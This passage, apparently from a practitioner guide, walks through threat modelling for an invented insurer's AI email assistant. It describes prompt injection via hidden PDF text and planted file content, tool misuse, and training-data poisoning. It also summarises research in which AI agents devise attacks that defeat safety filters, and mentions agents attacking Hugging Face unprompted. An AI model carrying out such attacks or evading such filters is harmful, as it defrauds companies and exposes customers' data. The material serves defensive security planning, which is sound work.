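The developers in the company trial got lists of threats but still had to work out which attackers could reach which parts of their product. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a threat model must define precisely what the attacker can see and do at every component of the system. They extend all four usual headings to cover this.

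An attacker's goal can extend beyond one model, such as harming every customer of a shared service. A threat model has to describe what the attacker knows about the preprocessing as well as the model. A team should assume that an attacker can give the model arbitrary inputs only if the real system allows it. If someone might tamper with the training data, the team should also examine the components that collect it. The threat model should also cover attacks that bypass the model. For example, researchers have manipulated a system's hardware, changed the source code that developers use to build a model, and extracted information from a machine's electromagnetic signals.

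Stating the attacker's goals, access and capability takes more work than writing "black-box attacker", but most of the details are facts about the product that somebody in the company already knows.

### An invented insurer's email assistant

The product and figures in this example are invented. An insurer sells travel and household policies to 200,000 customers, and its assistant answers about 400,000 emails a year. Software turns each email and its attachments into plain text. The assistant then retrieves the general policy terms and the customer's file, and writes a reply.

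The assistant also has two tools. One looks up a customer's record, and the other issues refunds of up to €150, including for small expenses that a policy covers, such as a hotel room after a cancelled flight. Both tools work only when the email comes from an address on a customer's record, and refunds go only to the bank account on that record. Another company supplies the language model, runs it on its own servers, and has fine-tuned it on 20,000 of the insurer's past email exchanges.

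A team can start by making an inventory of all the system's components. *AI Threats*, a book chapter for practitioners from No Starch Press, calls this an AI bill of materials. The insurer's inventory consists of email text, attachments, retrieved documents, the system prompt (the insurer's standing instructions to the model), weights (the model's parameters), fine-tuning data, outputs, tool calls and logs.

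### Goals as outcomes

Each goal should be an event the insurer could recognise without examining the model, such as making a payment it didn't owe. Prompt injection is a method and misclassification is a model error, so neither is a goal in this sense.

An attacker can succeed even when nothing in the system makes an error. Apruzzese and colleagues describe research on self-driving cars whose developers had tuned them to prioritize human silhouettes. Real cars stopped for "phantom" figures that had no depth. Apruzzese and colleagues consider that the whole system responded correctly, and attribute the attack's success to the policy the developers had chosen.

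The insurer has a similar weakness. Suppose a customer claims €140 for a hotel room and attaches a forged receipt and airline cancellation notice. The assistant reads both documents correctly, finds the right clause and pays the right amount for the claim it received. A careful employee would have done the same. The fraud works because the insurer decided not to check small claims with the airline, so a more accurate model wouldn't stop it.

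Writing goals as outcomes puts both kinds of attack on the same list.

| Outcome | Attack in which the model errs | Attack in which the model answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays an undue refund | Hidden text in a PDF makes the assistant ignore a policy's end date | A customer forges a receipt and an airline's notice |
| Someone obtains another customer's data | Hidden text makes the assistant look up a stranger's record | A thief takes over a customer's mailbox and asks for a copy of the policy |
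| A customer pays money to the attacker | Text in the customer's file makes the assistant give out the attacker's bank details | An employee changes the bank details in the general terms, and the assistant quotes them accurately |
| Customers can't get answers | Attachments make the assistant write extremely long replies | Thousands of ordinary emails fill the queue |

The insurer should also list the goals it has left out and explain why. It leaves out model stealing because the model belongs to the supplier and a copy of a refund assistant would be worth little to a rival. This reasoning would no longer hold if the insurer fine-tuned the model on its confidential pricing rules.

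### Access, component by component

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend stating the attacker's access to each component separately. An attacker with query access can send an input and observe the output of the whole system, which may differ from the model's output.

Grosse and colleagues' division into insiders and third parties is too coarse for the insurer, because a customer and a claims handler can access very different things. The insurer's table lists who has each kind of access.

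| Component | Who can read it | Who can change it | Who can query it | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email text | Sender, claims staff | Anyone | Anyone | A written reply; strangers get only general information |
| Attachments | Sender, claims staff | Anyone | Anyone | No separate output, but the content affects the reply |
| Retrieved documents | General terms: anyone. Customer files: that customer and claims staff | General terms: legal staff. Customer files: claims staff, and anyone who puts the policy number in a subject line | Anyone, indirectly, by emailing the assistant | Passages that the assistant may quote |
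| System prompt | Engineers, model supplier | Engineers | Nobody directly | Nothing by design, though the assistant may repeat parts of it |
| Weights | Model supplier | Model supplier | The insurer's software | Text, without probabilities |
| Fine-tuning data | Data team, model supplier | Data team; customers, through their past emails | Nobody directly | Nothing by design, though the model may repeat examples |
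| Outputs | Recipient, claims staff | The assistant | Not applicable | Prose, without a score or a reason code |
| Tool calls | Engineers | Engineers set the rules; the assistant chooses each call | Customers, through the assistant | Refund tool: a payment or a refusal. Lookup tool: any customer's full record |
| Logs | Engineers, auditors | Administrators, who can delete entries | Engineers | Emails, replies and tool calls from the past 90 days |

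The table shows a problem with the retrieved documents. The insurer's software files each attachment under whatever policy number appears in the subject line, so anyone who knows a customer's policy number can put text in that customer's file. The assistant will read that text the next time the customer writes.

A diagram of trust zones could hide this problem. In its example, No Starch Press treats the user's browser as a low-trust zone, the interface that handles requests as medium-trust, and the database and model behind it as high-trust. It assumes that data in the high-trust zone is accurate because the organisation controls that zone. The insurer also controls its database, but strangers wrote some of the text in it. Trust in a document should depend on who could have written it, wherever the company stores it.

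The lookup tool returns the record for any policy number, and only an instruction in the system prompt limits the assistant to looking up the sender's own policy. The model may not follow that instruction, so the table has to show what the tool would return in that case.

The last column also matters because attackers learn from the results they can observe. The only output the insurer's customers see is prose, but they can also check whether money reaches their bank account. The insurer can't hide a payment, so an attacker knows when a trick has worked.

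### Five kinds of attacker

An *anonymous outsider* can send emails and attachments, and can plant text in a customer's file if they know the policy number. They can't collect a refund or use the lookup tool, because their address isn't on any customer's record. Planted text could still lead the assistant to give a customer false payment instructions.

A *paying customer* can do all this and use both tools through the assistant. An outsider can become a customer by buying the insurer's cheapest travel policy for €25, so the insurer shouldn't treat customers as trustworthy merely because they have an account.

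A model's *supplier* has access that no customer has. It can read the system prompt and the fine-tuning data, and can change the weights. An attacker with this access might be a dishonest employee of the supplier or someone who has broken into its systems.

A threat model needs a separate entry for each insider job because access differs by job. Claims handlers can edit customers' files but not the system prompt, engineers can change the prompt, and some administrators can delete the logs that would reveal a change. No Starch Press draws one diagram for people who can use a model only through its interface, such as the insurer's customers, and another for people who can reach the training and production environments, such as its engineers.

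An *automated agent* has the same access as the account it uses. For example, a customer might let an AI agent handle their email and tell it to get a refund. The agent could try 50 versions of the request and keep the one that works, even if the customer never intended fraud. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can also attack systems nobody told them to attack. The insurer's threat model should assume that an agent has the same access as the account holder but makes many more attempts.

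### Capability as a set of budgets

Three kinds of limit restrict what an attacker can do with their access:

- An *enforced limit* is part of software that the attacker can't influence, and changing it requires new code and a second person's approval.
- A *setting* also restricts the attacker, but one administrator can change it in a minute.
- An *assumption* is the insurer's estimate of what an attacker has, and nothing prevents a real attacker from having more.

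The following entries describe a paying customer who wants undue refunds.

| Resource | Budget | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Emails per account | 20 a day | Setting |
| Accounts | 20, each with a different payment card | Assumption |
| Time | 30 days | Assumption |
| Money | €1,000, including €500 for 20 policies | Assumption |
| Skill | Can hide text in a PDF and use public attack tools; can't break into servers | Assumption |
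| Refunds per account | Three a year, each up to €150 | Enforced limit |
| Fine-tuning data | 100 of 20,000 exchanges (0.5%) | Enforced limit of five exchanges per account, multiplied by the assumed 20 accounts |
| Own customer file | Any number of documents, up to nearly the whole file | None |

The total number of queries is

accounts × emails per account per day × days = 20 × 20 × 30 = 12,000.

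This total is uncertain because it depends on one setting and two assumptions. If an administrator raised the daily limit to 200 during a busy week and forgot to lower it, the same attacker could send up to 120,000 queries. An outsider can create email addresses for free, so a limit per address hardly restricts them. The insurer therefore also limits unknown senders to a combined 1,000 emails a day, which is another setting.

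The attacker's money budget has to depend on the goal. No Starch Press describes criminals who set up a fake hotel, with a lobby and room service, to break into guests' computers through the Wi-Fi. They got into the email account of a mining company's chief executive and used it in 2024 to have millions of dollars sent to them. The hotel probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Nobody would spend that much to get €150 refunds, so €1,000 is a reasonable assumption for that goal. The records of 200,000 customers could be worth far more to a criminal, so the insurer needs to assume a larger budget for attacks on its data.

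The insurer should state how much data an attacker could alter, as both a count and a share. Grosse and colleagues give the example of a company where an attacker can reach 1% of the data, less than most academic attacks need. For the insurer, 1% would be 200 exchanges. The count is the more useful figure, because in the backdoor experiments on language models, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

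The limit of five exchanges per account makes a large difference. Without it, the attacker's 12,000 emails would be 3% of the year's 400,000, and a random sample of 20,000 exchanges would include about 600 of them. That is close to the 750 poisoned examples that the *SilentCall* attack needed, though the insurer's model may require a different number. The attacker also writes only the customer's half of each exchange, which makes it harder to teach the model a particular response.

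The same customer can alter 0.5% of the fine-tuning set but almost 100% of what the assistant retrieves about them, because they can supply nearly everything in their own file. A single figure for "alterable data" would not show this difference.

### From a vague entry to two tests

A tester given the entry "black-box attacker attempts prompt injection" wouldn't know how many accounts to use, what to look at or when to stop, because researchers use "black-box" for several different attackers. The rewritten entry includes these details.

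| Field | Vague entry | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Black-box attacker | Paying customer |
| Goal | Prompt injection | A refund that the policy doesn't owe |
| Knowledge | Not stated | Perfect for the published terms, limited for the system prompt, zero for the weights |
| Access | Not stated | Can send emails and PDFs; sees the reply and whether money arrives |
| Capability | Not stated | 20 accounts, 12,000 emails, 30 days, €1,000, public attack tools |

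The rewritten entry leads directly to a test of the whole system. The insurer gives testers 20 accounts on a copy of the product with simulated payments, and they send PDFs with hidden instructions. They can study each reply before writing the next email, as a real attacker would. The product fails if it issues any refund that isn't owed under the policy.

The query budget determines how much the testers can conclude from a pass. Suppose that each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, and that n attempts all fail. The highest value of p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

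p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If 300 attempts fail, p could still be about 1%, and an attacker who sent 12,000 emails could expect about 120 successes. The refund limits would stop the attacker at 60 refunds (three for each of 20 accounts), worth €9,000 in total. To show that the attacker should expect less than one success, the testers would need about 36,000 failed attempts, three times as many as the attacker could send. Even that would not be enough if a real attacker found a better trick than the testers did.

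In the second test, the tester assumes that the attacker has already fooled the model. A script replaces the assistant and sends the tools every kind of request a fooled assistant might make: a refund of €151, a fourth refund in the same year, a payment to a new bank account and access to another customer's record. The tools should reject them all. This test needs only a few requests, because the tools follow fixed rules and should respond the same way every time.

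The insurer's refund tool would pass, but its lookup tool would return the other customer's record. An engineer can fix this by making the lookup tool accept only the sender's policy number, which would protect the data even if the assistant followed hidden instructions.

### Evidence, owners and revision

No Starch Press recommends a report that describes the system's architecture, ranks the threats by severity and probability, sets out realistic attack scenarios and proposes specific defences. It also advises teams to update their threat models regularly. To make updates possible, the insurer should record how it knows each important assumption and who has to check it. Four entries might be:

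| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Test that would show it false | Revise when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheating customer can open at most 20 accounts in 30 days | The largest known fraud ring used 14 | Head of fraud | Try to buy 21 policies with different prepaid cards | The insurer sells a cheaper policy or stops checking cards |
| Senders see no scores | An engineer reviewed 500 replies | Lead engineer | Look for scores in replies and their email headers | The mail software changes |
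| Only the supplier has the weights | The contract and the supplier's latest security audit | Procurement manager | Search for public copies and try to download the model from an outside account | The supplier publishes the model or the insurer switches models |
| A customer can supply at most five fine-tuning examples | The code that selects the examples | Head of data | Run the code on test data in which one account has 1,000 emails | The data team starts another round of fine-tuning |

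The table shows that some of this evidence is weak. The figure of 14 accounts comes only from fraud that the insurer detected, so a larger ring may have escaped notice. The contract establishes what the supplier promised, which may differ from what it does. The owner of a weak entry can look for better evidence or plan for the assumption being wrong.

Two of the tests would have caught real problems, namely Proofpoint's scores in email headers and the public copy of Gmail's file-type model.

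A review of the whole document should also follow other changes, such as a new tool, a new source of retrieved documents, a higher refund limit, a new version of the model or any successful attack. The owner should be a role, such as head of fraud, rather than a named person, who may leave.

The insurer should also keep one stronger attacker as a *stress case*. This attacker has all the abilities of the ordinary cheating customer, and also knows the system prompt, has a copy of the weights to practise on, controls 2,000 accounts and has no time limit.

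With three refunds per account, the stronger attacker could take up to 2,000 × 3 × €150 = €900,000 in a year. This much is possible because the insurer limits refunds per customer but not in total. The insurer could require a person's approval once the day's refunds exceed a fixed total.

The stress case shouldn't determine what the insurer fixes first, but it shows how much damage would follow if several assumptions failed together.

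### What Article 15 and the insurance rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, but the insurer's assistant probably isn't one. In insurance, the Act classes systems as high-risk if they assess risks or set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page place claims management outside that category, even for health insurance. The insurer would still have to check the Act's other categories, and check again if it used the assistant for another purpose.

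The Commission also issued draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Day, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the guidelines aren't binding, but authorities will probably use them as a benchmark.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets these dates:

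| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, such as pricing life insurance | From 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that other EU safety laws regulate, under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly from that date on |
| Systems for use by public authorities, including older ones | Providers and deployers of older systems must comply by 2 August 2030 |

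The rule for older systems gives companies a legal reason to keep dated versions of a threat model. A company with a high-risk system might need to show what it changed after the duties began to apply, and when.

Article 15 is still a useful standard for the insurer. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, its defences must address tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs that cause the model to make a mistake, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. They must help the company prevent, detect and respond to attacks.

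The insurer's specification covers most of this but lacks a plan for responding to an attack. The plan should name someone who can switch off the refund tool at any hour and send customers' emails to staff instead.

The specification goes further than the article in other respects. The article doesn't define "unauthorised third parties". A customer who hides instructions in a PDF may count as one, since the insurer authorised them to send emails but not to control the assistant. An engineer who misuses their permission to edit the system prompt fits the phrase less well. The forged hotel receipt isn't clearly on the article's list of attacks, because it doesn't cause the model to make a mistake. The insurer covers all three cases by starting from the undue refund and asking who could cause it.

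Article 15 also requires companies to address feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release, where biased outputs could influence later inputs. The insurer could create such a loop if it fine-tuned the next version of its model on the assistant's replies. A reply that an attacker tricked the assistant into giving could then become a training example. Whether occasional fine-tuning counts as continued learning is debatable, but the risk is the same either way.

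The Act's introduction supports covering the whole system. Recital 76, in the copy published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, mentions attacks on training data and models, as well as on a system's other digital assets and underlying computer infrastructure.

Insurance and financial law already applies to the insurer. The *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU authority for insurance and pensions, explains to national supervisors how to interpret these rules for AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk. It adds no new requirements and draws on laws including the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires financial companies to have a well-documented framework for managing risks to their computer systems.

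Several of EIOPA's expectations match fields in the specification:

- Insurers should scale their measures to the risk, considering factors such as the number of customers affected, how autonomously the system acts and whether customers use it directly. The refund assistant therefore needs a fuller assessment than an internal tool that summarises meetings.
- Insurers remain responsible for systems that they buy. They should obtain information and assurances from suppliers, and can use contract clauses, audits and their own tests where a supplier keeps details secret. This supports the evidence column in the table of assumptions.
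- Tests should cover possible connections to other AI systems, which for this insurer would include customers' email agents.
- Systems should withstand attacks such as data poisoning, and insurers should have fallback plans to keep the business running.
- Insurers should review their approach to AI regularly, especially if the number, type or importance of their systems changes.

Neither Article 15 nor EIOPA's opinion requires a table of access or a query budget. An insurer could appear to address both documents by writing that it has "appropriate measures against adversarial attacks", but nobody could test that statement. A specification with these details gives a supervisor something to check. EIOPA plans to examine national supervisors' practices in this area in August 2027, two years after its opinion and four months before the first duties for high-risk systems apply.

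## Choosing which threats to defend against by cost and likelihood

The insurer can't afford every defence, and it needs more than a full list of attackers to decide what to fix first. The most alarming attack may be one that nobody has a reason to try. Apruzzese and colleagues propose that threat models include estimates of the costs to both the attacker and the defender.

### Three steps and two inequalities

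Biggio and Roli had advised designers to model the attacker, simulate the attack and develop a countermeasure if the attack has a relevant impact. Apruzzese and colleagues object that even a high-impact attack may not deserve a countermeasure if it is unlikely to happen. They add costs to the procedure in three steps:

1. Weigh the attacker's benefit against the attacker's cost. This gives the *likelihood* of the attack, which is highest when a large benefit costs little.
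2. Combine the likelihood with the damage the attack would do. This gives the *risk*.
3. Compare the risk with the cost of a countermeasure, including its upkeep. If the risk is high and the countermeasure is cheap, the answer is yes. If the risk is low and the countermeasure is expensive, the answer is no. Otherwise it is maybe.

They rate each quantity only as high or low. A team that has numbers can turn the first step into an inequality. An attack pays when

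p × G > c,

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, G is what the attacker gains from a success, and c is the cost of an attempt.

For the other two steps, suppose attackers make N attempts a year and each success does damage D. The expected yearly loss is L = N × p × D, and a defence pays when

L without the defence − L with the defence > the price of the defence.

G and D are separate because an attacker's gain often differs from the defender's loss, as Apruzzese and colleagues point out. A thief might sell a stolen customer record for €1, while the insurer spends €10 dealing with the theft. The attacker's cost should also include working time. They suggest estimating this from how long someone took to write the code, though they admit the measure is imperfect.

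### What refund fraud costs the insurer

The insurer's figures are again invented. Suppose a cheating customer hides instructions in a PDF, and 1% of attempts produce an undue refund of €150. Each attempt then brings in 0.01 × €150 = €1.50 on average. If an attempt costs €2, perhaps because the customer writes each email by hand, the customer loses an average of €0.50 per attempt. If software writes the emails and an attempt costs €0.20, the customer makes an average profit of €1.30.

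At 5,000 attempts a year, the insurer loses 5,000 × 0.01 × €150 = €7,500. It could require an employee to approve any refund above €50, which would cost €3,000 a year in staff time. Attackers would then ask for €50, and the loss would fall to €2,500. The rule would prevent €5,000 of losses for €3,000, so it is worth adopting, even though attacks would still be profitable because an attempt would bring in €0.50 on average and cost €0.20.

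The insurer could also spend €40,000 on a project to make the model resist hidden instructions. Even if it stopped every attack and the insurer had no approval rule, the savings would take more than five years to cover the cost.

These answers depend on the success rate. The next table keeps the price at €0.20 and the number of attempts at 5,000.

| Success rate | Attacker's profit per attempt | Yearly loss with no defence | Loss the approval rule prevents | Buy the rule? | Loss left for the project to prevent |
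|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −€0.05 | €750 | €500 | No | €750 |
| 0.5% | €0.55 | €3,750 | €2,500 | No | €3,750 |
| 1% | €1.30 | €7,500 | €5,000 | Yes | €2,500 |
| 10% | €14.80 | €75,000 | €50,000 | Yes | €25,000 |
| 20% | €29.80 | €150,000 | €100,000 | Yes | €50,000 |

The rule breaks even at a success rate of 0.6%. At 10%, the cheaper rule leaves only €25,000 of the €75,000 loss for the project to prevent, which makes the project look less worthwhile. With the rule in place, the project pays for itself within a year only if the success rate is above 16%. The last row also assumes that attackers have at least 334 accounts between them, because each account can get only three refunds a year.

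Testers therefore need to know how precise their estimate must be for the decision. If all 300 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be 1%, which leaves too much uncertainty to decide whether to buy the rule. Testers would need about 500 failed attempts, with no successes, to show that the rate is below 0.6%.

### Five threats in order

The insurer can compare its other threats in the same way. All amounts are per year.

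| Threat | Expected loss to the insurer | Defence and price | Loss prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief gets all customer records through the lookup tool | 2% chance × €2,000,000 = €40,000 | Return only the sender's own record: €2,000 | €40,000 | €38,000 |
| Customers forge receipts and airline notices | 150 paid claims × €140 = €21,000 | Check cancellations against flight data: €5,000 | €14,000 | €9,000 |
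| Hidden text triggers undue refunds | €7,500 | Approve refunds above €50: €3,000 | €5,000 | €2,000 |
| Attachments cause extremely long replies | 4 outages × €500 = €2,000 | Cap the length of replies: €200 | €1,500 | €1,300 |
| Planted text gives customers false bank details | €1,000 in handling complaints | File only documents from the customer's own addresses: €1,500 | €1,000 | −€500 |

The theft of records comes first, although it will probably not happen in any given year. The fix costs €2,000 and a theft would cost €2,000,000, so the fix pays for itself if the yearly chance of a theft is above 0.1%. The 2% is a guess, but the insurer only has to judge whether the real chance is above 0.1%, which is much easier than estimating it precisely.

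Forged documents come second, although a more robust model would do nothing about them.

### The argument that most companies don't need robust models

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most applications have no immediate need for a robust model, meaning one that an attacker can't easily subvert. Robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

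They set out this second cost in a formula. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a share q of its inputs are attacks, and a robust model is less accurate by z. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else, and that all errors cost the same. Leaving out training costs, the robust model is better when

z < A × q.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

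Raff and colleagues acknowledge that errors caused by attackers can cost orders of magnitude more than ordinary ones. Someone who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If an attacker's error costs r times as much, the condition becomes

z < r × q × A / (1 − q + r × q).

With r = 10, a robust model needs an accuracy of only 86.3% to be the better choice, and with r = 100 only 47.3%. The argument against buying robust models therefore depends on attacks being rare or on other controls being cheaper, not on the formula alone.

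For the insurer, both conditions roughly hold. Attacks make up 1.25% of its emails, and only 1% of attacks succeed. If an ordinary mistake costs €5 to fix, a robust model that made mistakes on an extra 0.4% of the other 395,000 emails would add €7,900 in costs. That is more than all the fraud losses it could prevent, even if the model were free.

Raff and colleagues suggest several cheaper controls. A company can cryptographically sign each training example together with its label to detect later changes, though this doesn't help if the attacker wrote the example. It can counter evasion by requiring a payment card to sign up, adding simple rules that don't involve machine learning, and retraining regularly so that attacks stop working. It can also have people check a random sample of the model's decisions to better estimate how common attacks are. In a random sample of 1,000 of the insurer's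 emails, reviewers would find about 12 attempts if they could recognise them.

One of their case studies describes how fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past facial recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million with false invoices. It recommends registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key, rather than using a more robust model.

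They make exceptions for governments, whose attackers may have a state's resources; financial institutions, where a successful attack can be very profitable; and companies whose commercially successful models other businesses build on. Robust models also make sense in products that attackers can take home and study, such as antivirus software.

The second exception might cover the insurer because it is a financial institution, but Raff and colleagues recommend that even these organisations assess all their models first and make the highest-risk ones more robust. The insurer's assistant would probably rank low because it can pay out at most €150 at a time. The third exception makes economic sense because a supplier can spread the cost across its customers. If 1,000 companies each lost €7,500 a year, their common supplier could prevent up to €7.5 million in annual losses with one €40,000 project.

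The likelihoods are the weakest part of the argument. Raff and colleagues say they inferred them from each scenario and "our judgment". They rate the likelihood of poisoning and all white-box attacks at about zero, and consider model theft unrealistic because building a model would be easier. Other evidence contradicts all three ratings. In one experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Anyone could download the file-type model that Gmail used, which made white-box attacks possible. The companies accused of copying Claude made over 16 million exchanges with it. Still, the Gmail case supports their main point, since robust training worked poorly there and Google solved the problem with a cheap scrambling step.

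### What expected losses leave out

One objection to ranking threats this way is that rare attacks can be catastrophic. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing €50 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of €50,000, but only the first could bankrupt the insurer. A company should therefore decide what single loss it could survive, put a hard limit on anything that could exceed it, and rank the remaining threats by expected loss.

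Attackers also adapt. If they responded to the approval rule by tripling their attempts to 15,000, the loss would return to its original €7,500. But they would have less reason to attack, because their yearly profit would drop from €6,500 to €4,500 and they would need at least 50 accounts. Raff and colleagues concede that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They recommend including robustness in long-term plans. A company should also redo its ranking after each new defence.

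Some of the harm falls on other people, and this objection is the hardest to answer with better estimates. The false bank details cost the insurer €1,000, so a €1,500 defence seems wasteful if only the insurer's losses count. If 20 customers a year also lose €400 each to the scam, the total loss rises to €9,000, and the defence saves €7,500 more than it costs. The threat then moves from last place to third. The insurer should include its customers' losses in the table even if it has no legal duty to repay them.

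### The falling price of skill

The refund attack loses money if each attempt costs €2 but is profitable at €0.20, so the ranking depends on what an attacker's work costs. Threat models often assume that skilled work is scarce. The winners of the phishing contest, for example, relied on expert knowledge of web code.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) explains why a shortage of skilled attackers has protected small targets. It calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and working out how to exploit it. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so criminals concentrate on popular software. If language models find the weaknesses and work out how to exploit them, small targets can become profitable too,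 and criminals can tailor attacks to each victim.

Language models can cost more than conventional tools. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords and other secrets. A conventional tool cost about $1.50, while the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100. But a language model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as the conventional tool, with fewer false alarms. The researchers also note that a cheap newer model did better than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price.

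*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model runs an extortion attack from start to finish for about $0.70 in model fees. That figure doesn't include the work of building the prototype.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures skill more directly, by tracking the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth each year. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, two newer models substantially exceeded both trends.

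Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to an AISI statement in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* (2026).

The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them, so these results don't show how well the models would do against a company that was watching for attacks. AISI also had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, which is too few to measure the strongest models well. But it limited how much text a model could process per task, which made the models look weaker than they are.

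AI agents can also devise attacks on other models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote and tested new attack methods, starting from a library of more than 30 existing ones. Their best method got past an OpenAI safety filter on 80% of test requests, while no existing method reached 50%. Against a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate was 100%, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. The agents mostly recombined known ideas and did much worse without the library. An attacker also needs the target's parameters to use these methods, although the agents used unrelated models to develop the one that beat the Meta model. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026), which used agents to improve membership inference, warns that attackers could use its system too.

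In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested an automated attacker closer to the insurer's cheating customer. It couldn't see the target model's internals, and it had at most 100 trial attempts per setting to learn an agent's weaknesses. With a single attempt at each new task, it succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best existing method. On the benchmark that tested only indirect prompt injection, its success rate averaged 20% against OpenAI's Codex and 25% against Anthropic's Claude Code.

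These rates may not apply to the insurer. Mao and colleagues ran both products on other companies' models, and their attacker could study the agent's actions during the trials, while the insurer's customers see only the reply and the payment. But if attacks on the insurer also succeeded 20% of the time, the €40,000 project might be worth buying. The insurer could try a cheaper fix first, since patching the specific conditions that attacks relied on lowered their success rate on one benchmark by 41 percentage points.

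Cheap skill can also undo a defence that used to deter attackers. To include the work of devising a trick, let F be the attacker's fixed costs and n the number of attempts. The whole scheme pays when

n × (p × G − c) > F.

Suppose the approval rule is in place and a cheating customer has 20 accounts, which allow 60 refunds of €50, or €3,000 in total. At a 1% success rate, getting those refunds takes 6,000 emails, which cost €1,200, and the 20 policies cost another €500. That leaves €1,300 to pay for the trick. If a specialist charges €2,000 to devise it, the customer loses €700. If an AI agent does it for €100, the customer makes €1,200.

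A threat model that relies on attackers being unskilled can go out of date even if the product doesn't change. The insurer assumed that a cheating customer could use public attack tools but couldn't break into servers. That assumption needs a date and regular review, especially now that AI agents have broken into Hugging Face.

The insurer should also ask which of its limits would hold if attackers could easily get the skill they need. The refund limits would, and so would the lookup tool's restriction to the sender's record. Keeping the parameters on the supplier's servers would still block attacks that need them, unless someone broke in. The assumption that an attacker can open only 20 accounts is less likely to hold.

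Testing also costs less when attacks cost less. At €0.20 an attempt, the insurer would spend €100 on the 500 attempts that could show whether it needs the approval rule.
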